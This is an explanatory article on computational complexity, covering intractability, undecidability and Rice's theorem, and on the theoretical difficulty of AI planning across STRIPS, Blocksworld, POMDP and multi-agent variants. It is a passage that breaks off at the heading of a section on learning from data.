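# Whether planning and other intelligent behaviours require intractable or unprovable algorithms

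## What "intractable" and "unprovable" mean

Planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Computer scientists have proved that planning, inference and learning, in their general form, are intractable, meaning roughly that no program solves every case in a reasonable time, or undecidable, meaning that no program answers every case correctly however long it runs. Other theorems show that the reliability of certain powerful programs cannot be proved.

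Some people take these results to show that human-like AI is infeasible. Others reply that minds must be solving easier problems than the theory assumes, or that methods without guarantees are good enough. Still others think intelligence goes beyond what can be proved. Judging these views requires knowing what the theorems prove, which is often narrower than the words "intractable" and "unprovable" suggest.

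### Problems, instances and running time

In the theory of computation, a *problem* is a general question with a range of inputs, such as "Is there a round trip through these cities no longer than this limit?" An *instance* of that problem supplies specific inputs, such as forty named cities, the distances between them and a limit of 3,000 kilometres. An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out. Some computer scientists use the word only for methods that have been proved to work. The sense that matters for arguments about minds is wider and includes heuristics, which are rules that guide a search or pick an answer with no guarantee of doing well.

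Computer scientists measure the work an algorithm requires by counting steps, which Mole (2025) describes in *Computational Complexity* as simple logical operations. The count depends on the size of the input, usually written *n*, which means the input's length as written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* shows why this definition of size matters. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trying every smaller number as a divisor is impractical, since each extra binary digit doubles the work. Euclid's method for finding out whether two numbers share a factor needs only about five divisions per decimal digit, so it is practical even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

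Euclid's method runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², bounds the number of steps. Trial division takes exponential time, growing like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, *n*² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A problem is *intractable* if no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time. People also call algorithms intractable, but strictly the term applies to problems, since a slow algorithm doesn't show that a problem is intractable. For example, sorting a list by trying every possible order takes longer than exponential time, but other algorithms sort in polynomial time.

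The definition of a polynomial algorithm does not guarantee that it is practical. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He defends equating "polynomial" with "practical" on empirical grounds, saying that the two have coincided so often that theorists became comfortable doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* supports this defence, reporting that very few problems with polynomial algorithms have resisted attempts to bring the exponent below 7 and the constant factor below 1,000.

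### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they demand. P holds the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time; "do these two numbers share a factor?" is one. NP holds the problems whose yes-answers come with short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The round trip belongs here: finding a cheap enough tour may be very hard, but given a tour anybody can add up the distances. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and Aaronson warns against the common misreading "non-polynomial".)

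PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win in Go on an *n*-by-*n* board, when a rule ends the game after *n*² rounds. A program can explore one line of play at a time and erase it before trying the next, so it needs little memory, though the search can take a long time. Planning in its basic form is also in PSPACE. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and includes the same question for chess on an *n*-by-*n* board with no limit on the length of the game.

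Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proven that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one class in the chain must be larger than the one before it, but nobody has proven which. In particular, nobody has proven that P differs from NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that it does, as Aaronson reports, and most claims of intractability in the debate about AI depend on that assumption.

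### Reduction, hardness and completeness

A *reduction* is a fast translation that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about dots and lines. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each offering three options, such as "*p*, or not *q*, or *r*". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause. In the translation, each clause becomes a triangle of dots labelled with its three options, and lines also join every letter to its negation. The question is then whether one can pick as many dots as there are clauses with no line between any two of them. Such a selection must take exactly one dot from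 each triangle and can never include both a letter and its negation, so making the chosen options true satisfies every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives such a selection. A fast program for the dot problem could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, is NP-complete, and Richard Karp soon published a list of 21 NP-complete problems from many areas of mathematics. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

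### Worst cases and exact answers

All of these classes describe the *worst case*, meaning the time or memory needed for the hardest instance of each size. A problem can be NP-hard because of rare instances that never arise in practice. Satisfiability is the standard example, since programs quickly solve large families of instances of practical interest. Average-case difficulty is a separate measure, and defining it requires specifying how likely each instance is. If P differs from NP, any fast program for an NP-hard problem must fail on some instances, but we can't tell from worst-case hardness alone which ones they are or whether a user would ever notice.

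The theorems also usually concern exact answers. Suppose a museum wants to use as few guards as possible while having one at an end of every corridor. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple method never uses more than twice that number. It finds an unguarded corridor, posts a guard at both ends, and repeats until every corridor is guarded. No two corridors chosen this way share an end, so even the best arrangement needs at least one guard for each of them. Many NP-hard problems, though not all, can be approximated with a similar guarantee.

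Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Ordinary chess, on 64 squares, is finite, so a big enough table of positions would solve it, and the result about *n*-by-*n* boards does not strictly apply.

### Problems that no program solves

Undecidability is a stronger limit than intractability, because no algorithm can solve an undecidable problem for every input. The classic example, from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If some program H could always do this correctly, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops".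 When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

Limiting the search can turn an undecidable problem into one that is merely intractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes David Hilbert's question of whether a procedure could determine if any given statement of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no procedure can. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel raised a more limited question, whether a given statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. This is decidable, because a computer can try every string up to that length, though Aaronson remarks that for an *n* of 1,000 the universe would run down before the search finished. Suitably formalised, Gödel's problem is in NP, because checking a given proof is quick even if finding one is not.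 It is also known to be NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP reduces to it.

### What a proof of correctness is

Proving a program correct requires an exact statement of what the program should do (the specification), a set of axioms and rules of inference (the formal system), and a chain of steps in that system from the program's text to the specification (the derivation).

Merge sort, for example, splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The specification is that the output must contain exactly the input's items, in ascending order. A list of one item already meets this specification. For a longer list, if the method works on all lists shorter than it, then both halves are sorted correctly, and taking the smaller front item each time keeps the merged list in order and loses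 nothing. By induction, the method works on lists of every length.

A derivation can be flawless and still prove the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each inference. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, written while the checks were still running, explained that experts also had to confirm that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and hid no extra assumptions. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community confirmed both points the next day, along with the derivation itself, which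 runs to some 17 million lines. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it, which illustrates that a proof can establish a claim without anyone understanding why the claim is true.

### Unproven, unprovable, undecidable

*Unproven* describes the state of knowledge on a given date. If the checks on Alpöge's code hold up, the Riemann hypothesis stopped being unproven in November 2026, having been provable all along. *Unprovable* describes a true statement and a particular formal system: the statement has no proof there, though it may have one in a stronger system. *Undecidable* describes a problem with infinitely many instances. A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. (Logicians also call a statement undecidable when a system can neither prove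 nor refute it, which has caused a good deal of muddle.)

Undecidability and unprovability are related. Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements had a proof of non-halting for every program that runs for ever. Then one could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching through all the system's proofs, until either the program halted or a proof turned up that it never would. No algorithm can decide the halting problem, so some program runs for ever without the system having a proof that it does. This result is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

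### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a result that rules out a general checker for program correctness. In modern terms, the result covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

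Such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. For example, if a checker could recognise every program that squares its input, we could use it to find out whether any program A halts on input *i*. We would write a new program that runs A on *i*, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when A halts on *i*, so checking the new program would show whether A halts. The same method works for other behavioural properties.

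Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking all programs. Particular programs can still have proofs, as Rice himself noted: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Merge sort, for example, can be proved correct by induction. Programmers can also write in restricted languages that make checking possible, or supply a proof along with the code, and the theorem does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". Anyone who argues from Rice's theorem that an AI system cannot be provably correct has to explain why its designers would have to verify an arbitrary program when they can choose which one to write.

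### Fast or slow, proven or unproven

Intractability and unprovability are independent, and four programs are enough to show it.

Merge sort is both fast and proven. It needs roughly *n* log *n* comparisons, about ten thousand for a list of a thousand items.

Breadth-first search over a planning task has an equally good proof of correctness, but it can take far too long to run. The task might describe a warehouse by facts that are true or false, which actions can change. The search checks every situation one action away from the start, then every situation two actions away, and so on. It is sound (any plan it returns works) and complete (it finds a plan if there is one), and the plan it finds is as short as possible. However, *n* facts allow up to 2ⁿ situations, so with a hundred facts, a full search at a billion situations a second could take about 40 trillion years.

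By contrast, a trained neural network labels a photograph with a fixed number of multiplications and additions, often within a fraction of a second, but nobody has proven that the label is always right. It is hard to see how such a proof could start, because nobody has exactly specified what counts as a "photograph of a cat". Researchers have proven narrower properties of some networks, such as that no tiny change to a particular image alters its label.

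The last program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program is only a few lines long, but there is no known proof that it ever halts and no known bound on how long it would run before halting. If it does halt, running it for long enough would prove that, but if it never halts, a proof of that may or may not exist in any given formal system.

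### The inference in dispute

Aaronson argues that computability theory does not rule out a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one has enough evidence to conclude that the other is conscious. Then a finite table with a suitable reply for every possible conversation so far would pass the test. The table would not fit in the observable universe, though, and a sceptic could conjecture that every program passing the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this conjecture and little hope of proving it, given that nobody has yet proved even that P differs from NP.

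Most arguments in the field are less direct. They go through a theorem that somebody has actually proven, in three steps:

1. Model a capability, such as planning, as a formal problem.
2. Show that the problem is intractable or undecidable.
3. Conclude that whatever has the capability runs an intractable or unprovable algorithm, or that nobody can build such a thing.

The second step is mathematics and, apart from the assumption about P and NP, is rarely where the argument goes wrong. The first step involves choices about which instances to admit and whether to demand exact answers. The third needs a premise that the theorem does not establish, namely that people, or the machines meant to match them, solve every instance the model admits. Planning a week's errands well does not show this. The third step also treats a result about problems as if it were a result about programs. No algorithm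 answers every instance of an undecidable problem, but a program that answers some instances and gives no answer for the rest may still have a proof that all its answers are correct.

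## How hard planning is in theory

Planning is a good test of this three-step argument because researchers settled early on a formal model of it and have since worked out the complexity of dozens of variants. These range from easy to undecidable, and a small change in what the model allows can move a problem up or down several complexity classes.

### The STRIPS model

The model takes its name from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. A STRIPS task consists of:

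- a finite set of *facts*, each true or false at any moment, such as "block A is on the table";
- a finite set of *actions*, each with *preconditions* (facts that must be true, or in some versions false, before the action is possible), an *add list* of facts that the action makes true and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false;
- an *initial state*, which fixes every fact as true or false;
- a *goal*, which lists the facts that must be true, or false, at the end.

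A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it begins and the goal holds after the last one.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three blocks, where C sits on A. The action "move C from A to the table" has the preconditions "C is clear" (nothing is on it) and "C is on A". It adds "C is on the table" and "A is clear", and deletes "C is on A". Encoded this way, *b* blocks need *b*² + *b* facts and *b*³ − *b*² actions, so ten blocks need 110 facts and 900 actions.

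A task with *n* facts has 2ⁿ possible states, because each fact can be true or false. The 110 facts about ten blocks allow about 10³³ combinations, although many, such as a block resting on two others, can never occur. Helmert and Röger (2024) point out in *Planning and Optimization* that ordinary route-finding methods solve planning in time polynomial in the number of states. Unlike a road map, which lists every junction, a STRIPS task lists only the facts, and the set of states they imply is exponentially larger than the task's description.

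Finding any valid plan is called *satisficing planning*, and finding a best one, such as the shortest, is called *optimal planning*. Theorists study each through a yes-or-no question. For satisficing planning, they ask whether a plan exists, and for optimal planning, whether one exists with at most *k* actions. Producing a plan is at least as hard as answering the corresponding question, and it can be harder.

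### A plan too long to write down

A planning task can use *n* facts as the digits of a binary number, with 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. The bits are numbered from the right, and there are *n* actions, one for each bit. Action *i* is possible when bit *i* is 0 and all the lower bits are 1. It sets bit *i* to 1 and resets the lower bits to 0. Every bit starts at 0, and the goal is for all of them to be 1.

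For *n* = 3, the only plan has seven steps:

| Step | Action | Bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 001 |
| 2 | 2 | 010 |
| 3 | 1 | 011 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 101 |
| 6 | 2 | 110 |
| 7 | 1 | 111 |

Each action adds one to the binary number, and the only action possible in each state is the one for the lowest bit that is still 0. The plan therefore counts from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. A proof that P equals NP would not help, because the plan would still take that long to write out.

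The yes-or-no question about this task is easy, though, and so is carrying out the plan for as long as anyone cares to, since the next step is always forced. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, make the same observation about the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short calculation gives the length of the shortest solution, but the solution itself is exponentially long. (With three discs it also takes seven moves, and the discs move in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1.)

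Nobody carries out plans of 10³⁰ steps, so human planners have not overcome this difficulty either. Planning supports the claim that intelligence requires intractable algorithms only if planning is hard even when short plans are enough.

### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that polynomial memory is enough to answer the question, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it.

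Polynomial memory is enough. A task with *n* facts never needs a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more, because a plan that long would pass through some state twice, and the steps between the two visits could be cut. A program can therefore guess one action at a time and give up when its step count reaches 2ⁿ. It stores only the current state and the count, each of which takes about *n* bits. If a plan exists, some sequence of guesses finds it.

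Real computers can't rely on lucky guesses, but in 1970 Walter Savitch proved that an ordinary program can replace a guessing one while at most roughly squaring the memory. Applied to planning, his method checks whether one can get from state S to state T in at most *N* steps by trying every state M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether one can get from S to M in *N*/2 steps and then, reusing the same memory, from M to T in *N*/2 steps. It does each of these checks in the same way. With *n* facts, *N* starts at 2ⁿ, and halving it down to 1 takes *n* rounds, so the program never has more than about *n* unfinished checks in memory. For 100 facts, a few kilobytes would be enough. The running time, however, can reach something like 2 to the power *n*², because each round may try all 2ⁿ halfway points and the rounds multiply.

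The other half of the proof turns computation into planning. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer: a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A rule might read "in state *q*, if the cell contains *a*, write *b*, move right and go into state *r*". Helmert and Röger translate a machine that uses a limited stretch of tape into a STRIPS task with facts for the machine's state, the position of the head and the symbol in each cell. The rule just given becomes one action for each cell. For cell 7:

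- *Preconditions:* the machine is in state *q*, the head is at cell 7, cell 7 contains *a*.
- *Delete list:* the same three facts.
- *Add list:* the machine is in state *r*, the head is at cell 8, cell 7 contains *b*.

The initial state describes the tape with the input written on it, and the goal is for the machine to reach its accepting state. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts the input. A machine with 20 states, three symbols and 1,000 cells translates into at most 60,000 actions, so the translation is fast. It works for every problem a machine can solve with polynomial memory, so a fast planner would solve all those problems quickly.

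At most one action is possible at each point in these tasks, because the machine applies one rule at a time. The planner has no decisions to make, so the difficulty lies in predicting where a long sequence of forced actions ends.

Optimal planning is also PSPACE-complete, so requiring a shortest plan doesn't move the general problem into a higher complexity class. Helmert and Röger also note that planning has no polynomial algorithm unless P equals PSPACE, and is not even in NP unless NP equals PSPACE. If NP and PSPACE differ, as theorists expect, some solvable tasks have no short evidence that they are solvable.

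### Restricting the actions

The hard tasks above encode Turing machines, which leaves open whether planning is easy when actions are simpler. Bylander tested this by limiting the number of preconditions and effects, where an effect is an entry on the add or delete list. Planning stays PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects. The same holds with one effect and any number of preconditions, or with one precondition and any number of effects. These results are hard to predict by intuition, and Bylander had to correct his own earlier papers, which stated that the one-precondition case was only NP-complete.

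He also conjectured that with one effect and a fixed number of preconditions, the problem would fall into a regular series of classes below PSPACE. Anders Jonsson and colleagues disproved this in 2014 by showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with two preconditions and one effect.

When each action has one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP. It would if every solvable task had a plan of polynomial length, so Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues looked for the tasks whose shortest plans are as long as possible (*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, 2026). The maximum was 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, and the six-fact result took a computer about two weeks to verify. The binary counter, whose actions have more preconditions and effects, would need 31 and 63. This difference suggests that plans in the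 restricted form grow slowly, but six facts is a small sample. For larger tasks, the general bound that Edelkamp and colleagues prove under a mild condition excludes only a quarter of the states, so plans could still be exponentially long.

Removing the delete lists makes a bigger difference. Facts then only accumulate, so a plan never needs more than *n* steps and the problem drops to NP. It is still NP-complete if preconditions may require a fact to be false. Bylander shows this by translating 3-SAT into a planning task. For each variable *p*, one action selects "*p* is true" unless "*p* is false" has already been selected, and another does the reverse. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once a selection makes it true, and the goal is to mark every clause. Without delete lists, a wrong selection can't be undone.

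If preconditions must also be positive, no action can block another, so a program can apply every possible action until nothing new becomes true and then check whether the goal holds. This takes polynomial time. Finding a *shortest* plan is still NP-complete, even when each action has one precondition and one effect. One action may help with several parts of the goal, and it is hard to choose the smallest set of actions that covers them all.

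Deciding whether a plan exists is also easy if actions have no preconditions, or if each action has only positive preconditions and a single effect. The second case is easy because the planner can do all the adding first and all the deleting afterwards.

Bylander stressed that the hardness results hold for any kind of planner, whether hierarchical, reactive or based on past cases. He wrote that intractable theories can't explain intelligence because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". He accepted heuristics where partial or approximate solutions are good enough, but called his results discouraging for planners meant to work in every domain. He expected the study of general planning to turn into the study of many special-purpose problems, each with its own algorithm.

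### Blocksworld

Blocksworld, the best-known special-purpose problem, is the task of turning one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) analyses a version in which all blocks are the same size, the table has room for every block, and the planner may move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it.

Finding some plan is easy. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

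Gupta and Nau also give a slightly smarter method. It moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise puts a misplaced block on the table. Every block that starts in the wrong place has to move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is never more than double the shortest length. The running time grows with the cube of the task's size.

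Finding a shortest plan for rearranging stacks of blocks is NP-hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A can't go onto E until D has left, and D can't go onto C until A has left, so one of them must make an extra move to the table. With many blocks, deadlocks overlap, and moving one well-chosen block can break several at once. Choosing the fewest blocks that break every deadlock is as hard as finding the fewest arrows to erase from a diagram so that no loops remain, which is a known NP-complete problem.

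This surprised planning researchers, who had used Blocksworld mainly to illustrate a different difficulty. In the standard example, Sussman's anomaly, C is on A and B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that works on one part of the goal at a time may put A on B, then have to undo this to put B on C. Tasks like this contain no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's simple method solves them with the fewest possible moves. Specifying the position of every block in the goal makes no real difference to how hard it is to find shortest plans. When Gupta and Nau asked several prominent researchers about this version of the problem, some thought it would obviously be easy and others thought it would obviously be hard.

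Other versions of Blocksworld are harder still. If the table has limited room and no block may rest on a smaller one, the shortest plans for some tasks are exponentially long.

### Benchmark domains and Sokoban

Researchers compare planners on standard sets of tasks, many of them from the International Planning Competitions. In 2003, after the first two competitions, Malte Helmert was surprised how little anyone knew about the complexity of these tasks, apart from Blocksworld. He set out to fill this gap in *Complexity results for standard benchmark domains in planning* (2003), and extended the work to the 2002 and 2004 competitions in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006). His results cover almost the whole range of complexity found in restricted STRIPS.

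In five planning domains involving deliveries, vehicles, planetary rovers and satellites, a planner can quickly find a plan by achieving the parts of the goal one at a time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In the card game FreeCell, generalised to decks of any size, even deciding whether a deal has a solution is NP-complete.

In one domain, restoring power to a damaged electricity network, a polynomial algorithm can find even the shortest plans. The algorithm opens every switch that connects a healthy line to a faulty one, then closes other switches one at a time, each time choosing one that brings power to at least one more line. These tasks were still very hard for general-purpose planners of the time, which, unlike a program written for this domain, had to find the method themselves.

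A domain about moving aircraft around an airport is at the other end. Each stretch of taxiway holds one aircraft, and safety rules keep neighbouring stretches empty. Helmert proved that planning in this domain is PSPACE-complete by showing that aircraft on a suitable network of taxiways behave like tokens in a sliding puzzle. In some of the resulting tasks, even the shortest plan is exponentially long. Some of the competition's own tasks used real data from Munich Airport, but the proof gives no reason to think these are among the hard ones, because its hard layouts come from the puzzle.

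The same gap is clearer in a domain about communicating computer processes, where the goal is to reach a state in which every process is stuck. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, but the competition used only two families of tasks from it, and for each a fixed procedure gives a shortest plan in polynomial time.

In the computer game Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. The keeper can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete when levels can be of any size. People nevertheless solve many published levels. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because each published level has a fixed size and designers choose levels that people can solve.

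### Schematic actions

Planning tasks are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, where one schematic action such as "move *x* from *y* to *z*" stands for a separate action for every choice of objects. If schematic actions and relations can have any number of variables, a short description can define exponentially many facts, and therefore doubly exponentially many states. Erol and colleagues showed that deciding whether a plan exists is then complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

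This result is stronger than PSPACE-completeness in that it shows that planning with unrestricted schematic actions is intractable whether or not P equals NP, because EXPSPACE contains EXPTIME, which is larger than P.

Erol and colleagues also found that, if existing conjectures about the complexity classes hold, deciding whether there is a plan of at most *k* steps is easier here than deciding whether there is any plan, although it is normally at least as hard. Plans can be doubly exponential in length, whereas a bound *k* written in binary limits the search to plans of at most exponential length. The question with the bound is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes-answers have evidence of exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

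The extra difficulty disappears if one fixes the schematic actions and varies only the objects, the initial state and the goal. Every such domain is in PSPACE. Blocksworld is an example, since its rules stay the same however many blocks there are. To claim that everyday planning is EXPSPACE-hard, one would have to argue that people face new kinds of action with ever more variables, not just more objects.

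### Chance and hidden information

STRIPS assumes that the planner knows the initial state and that every action has one predictable result. Dropping these assumptions raises the complexity again. Helmert and Röger list complexity results for planning with *nondeterministic* actions, which have several possible outcomes, where the plan must reach the goal whichever outcomes occur.

If the planner can see every outcome, a plan has to specify what to do in each state that may arise. A program can compute such a plan by working backwards from the goal through all 2ⁿ states. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

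If the planner gets no observations after it starts, it must track the set of states it might be in, called a *belief state*. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets of states. A plan is a path through these sets. Savitch's halfway-point method can search for one, but with n facts, storing a single set may take 2ⁿ bits. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

If the planner can observe only some facts, its plan must specify what to do in each belief state, depending on what it observes. Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that deciding whether such a plan exists is complete for 2-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the input.

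Engineers often attach probabilities to the outcomes of actions and ask for a plan with a high enough expected reward. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a planner acts on imperfect observations of a state that changes partly by chance. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited to the number of states. A polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem when the planner can always see the state.

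POMDP planning is in a smaller class (PSPACE) than Rintanen's problem (2-EXPTIME) because the two models describe tasks differently, not because adding probabilities makes planning easier. A POMDP normally lists its states one by one, whereas Rintanen's planner receives only a list of facts, which is exponentially shorter. Complexity theorists measure difficulty against the length of the input, so the same physical situation can fall into different classes depending on how someone describes it.

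### Several cooperating agents

In 2002, Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein extended POMDPs to two or more agents that share a reward but each see only their own observations. Deciding whether the team has a good enough joint plan is NEXPTIME-complete, even with only two agents and a limited number of steps. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem, and the proof doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

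The added difficulty comes from the lack of communication. Two robots searching a building without radio contact, for example, each need a table that lists what to do after every possible series of observations, and the number of series grows exponentially with the number of steps. The best entry in one robot's table depends on what the other robot might be doing at that moment, which depends on the other robot's table. If the robots could share every observation instantly, they would in effect be a single planner, and the problem would drop back to PSPACE.

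The NEXPTIME-completeness theorem concerns joint plans that are guaranteed to reach a given standard in every possible situation. People routinely cooperate without constant contact, but nobody has shown that human teams find such plans, so their cooperation doesn't mean they solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem.

### When planning becomes undecidable

A STRIPS task has finitely many facts, so it can only simulate a Turing machine with a limited tape. A model without this limit may be able to simulate machines with an unlimited tape. If it can, then whether a plan exists is undecidable, because deciding it would solve the halting problem.

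David Chapman published the first such theorems in 1987, in an analysis of his planner TWEAK. He proved planning undecidable but did not identify which feature was responsible. Bylander notes that TWEAK's actions could introduce objects that their preconditions did not mention, which in effect allowed a plan to create new objects. Erol and colleagues later identified which features make planning undecidable. Planning is always decidable with a finite number of objects and no function symbols. With infinitely many objects and a finite initial state, it is undecidable if actions have delete lists or negative preconditions, and decidable if they have neither.

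Function symbols are enough on their own to make planning undecidable. A function symbol builds new names out of old ones. Given a cell called 0 and a symbol "next", one can write next(0), next(next(0)) and so on, so a few actions can refer to infinitely many facts. Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is then undecidable even when actions have no delete lists and at most one precondition each. They treated an action that needs B and adds A as the logical rule "A follows if B does". This makes planning without delete lists equivalent to logic programming, for which undecidability results already existed. A systematic search will still find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. Planning becomes decidable again if the rules contain no cycles and the goal limits how far back a search has to go.

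Chapman said that one of his undecidable cases had actions whose effects are a function of the situation. Several researchers took this to mean conditional effects, such as "if the light is on, pressing the switch turns it off". Erol and colleagues showed that conditional effects change neither the decidability nor the complexity of planning, and that Chapman's theorem was about function symbols.

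Numbers can also lift the limit. A planning task may include quantities such as fuel or money, and if a variable can hold arbitrarily large whole numbers, one number can encode the entire contents of a Turing machine's tape. Two counters that actions can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Helmert and Röger report that planning with numeric variables is undecidable in most variations, which Helmert proved in 2002. A fuel gauge that shows whole litres up to a fixed maximum does not make planning undecidable, because it has finitely many readings and ordinary facts can represent them.

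Probabilistic planning can be undecidable even with finitely many states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that when a planner can't fully observe the state and has no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. The planner's beliefs about which state it is in are probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, and tiny differences between them can carry an unlimited amount of information.

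In the numeric and probabilistic cases, planning becomes decidable again if the number of steps has a fixed limit, because there are then only finitely many plans to try. Every real robot or person has such a limit, since robots eventually stop working and people die. Anyone who argues from these theorems to a limit on intelligence therefore needs to explain why a model with no limit on steps is the right one for real planning.

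### Complexity by variant

In the table, "any plan" refers to satisficing planning and "shortest plan" to optimal planning.

| Variant | Assumption | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS, any or shortest plan | Known initial state, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete |
| STRIPS, any plan | Two preconditions and one effect per action | PSPACE-complete |
| STRIPS, any plan | One precondition and one effect per action | NP-hard and in PSPACE; exact class unknown |
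| No delete lists, any or shortest plan | Negative preconditions allowed | NP-complete |
| No delete lists, any plan | Positive preconditions only | Polynomial |
| No delete lists, shortest plan | Positive preconditions only | NP-complete |
| Blocksworld, any plan | Equal blocks, room for all on the table | Polynomial |
| Blocksworld, shortest plan | Equal blocks, room for all on the table | NP-hard |
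| Power restoration, shortest plan | Each switch joins at most two lines | Polynomial |
| FreeCell, any plan | Decks of any size | NP-complete |
| Airport traffic and Sokoban, any plan | Layouts of any size | PSPACE-complete |
| Schematic actions, any plan | Actions are part of the input, with any number of variables | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Nondeterministic actions | Planner sees the full state | EXPTIME-complete |
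| Nondeterministic actions | Planner sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Nondeterministic actions | Planner sees part of the state | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| POMDP | States listed one by one, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more cooperating agents | As for POMDPs, with private observations | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Function symbols, any plan | No restrictions against circular rules | Undecidable |
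| Infinitely many objects, any plan | Delete lists or negative preconditions | Undecidable |
| Numeric variables, any plan | No upper limit on the numbers | Undecidable in most versions |
| Probabilistic planning | State partly hidden, no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable |

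## The claim that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

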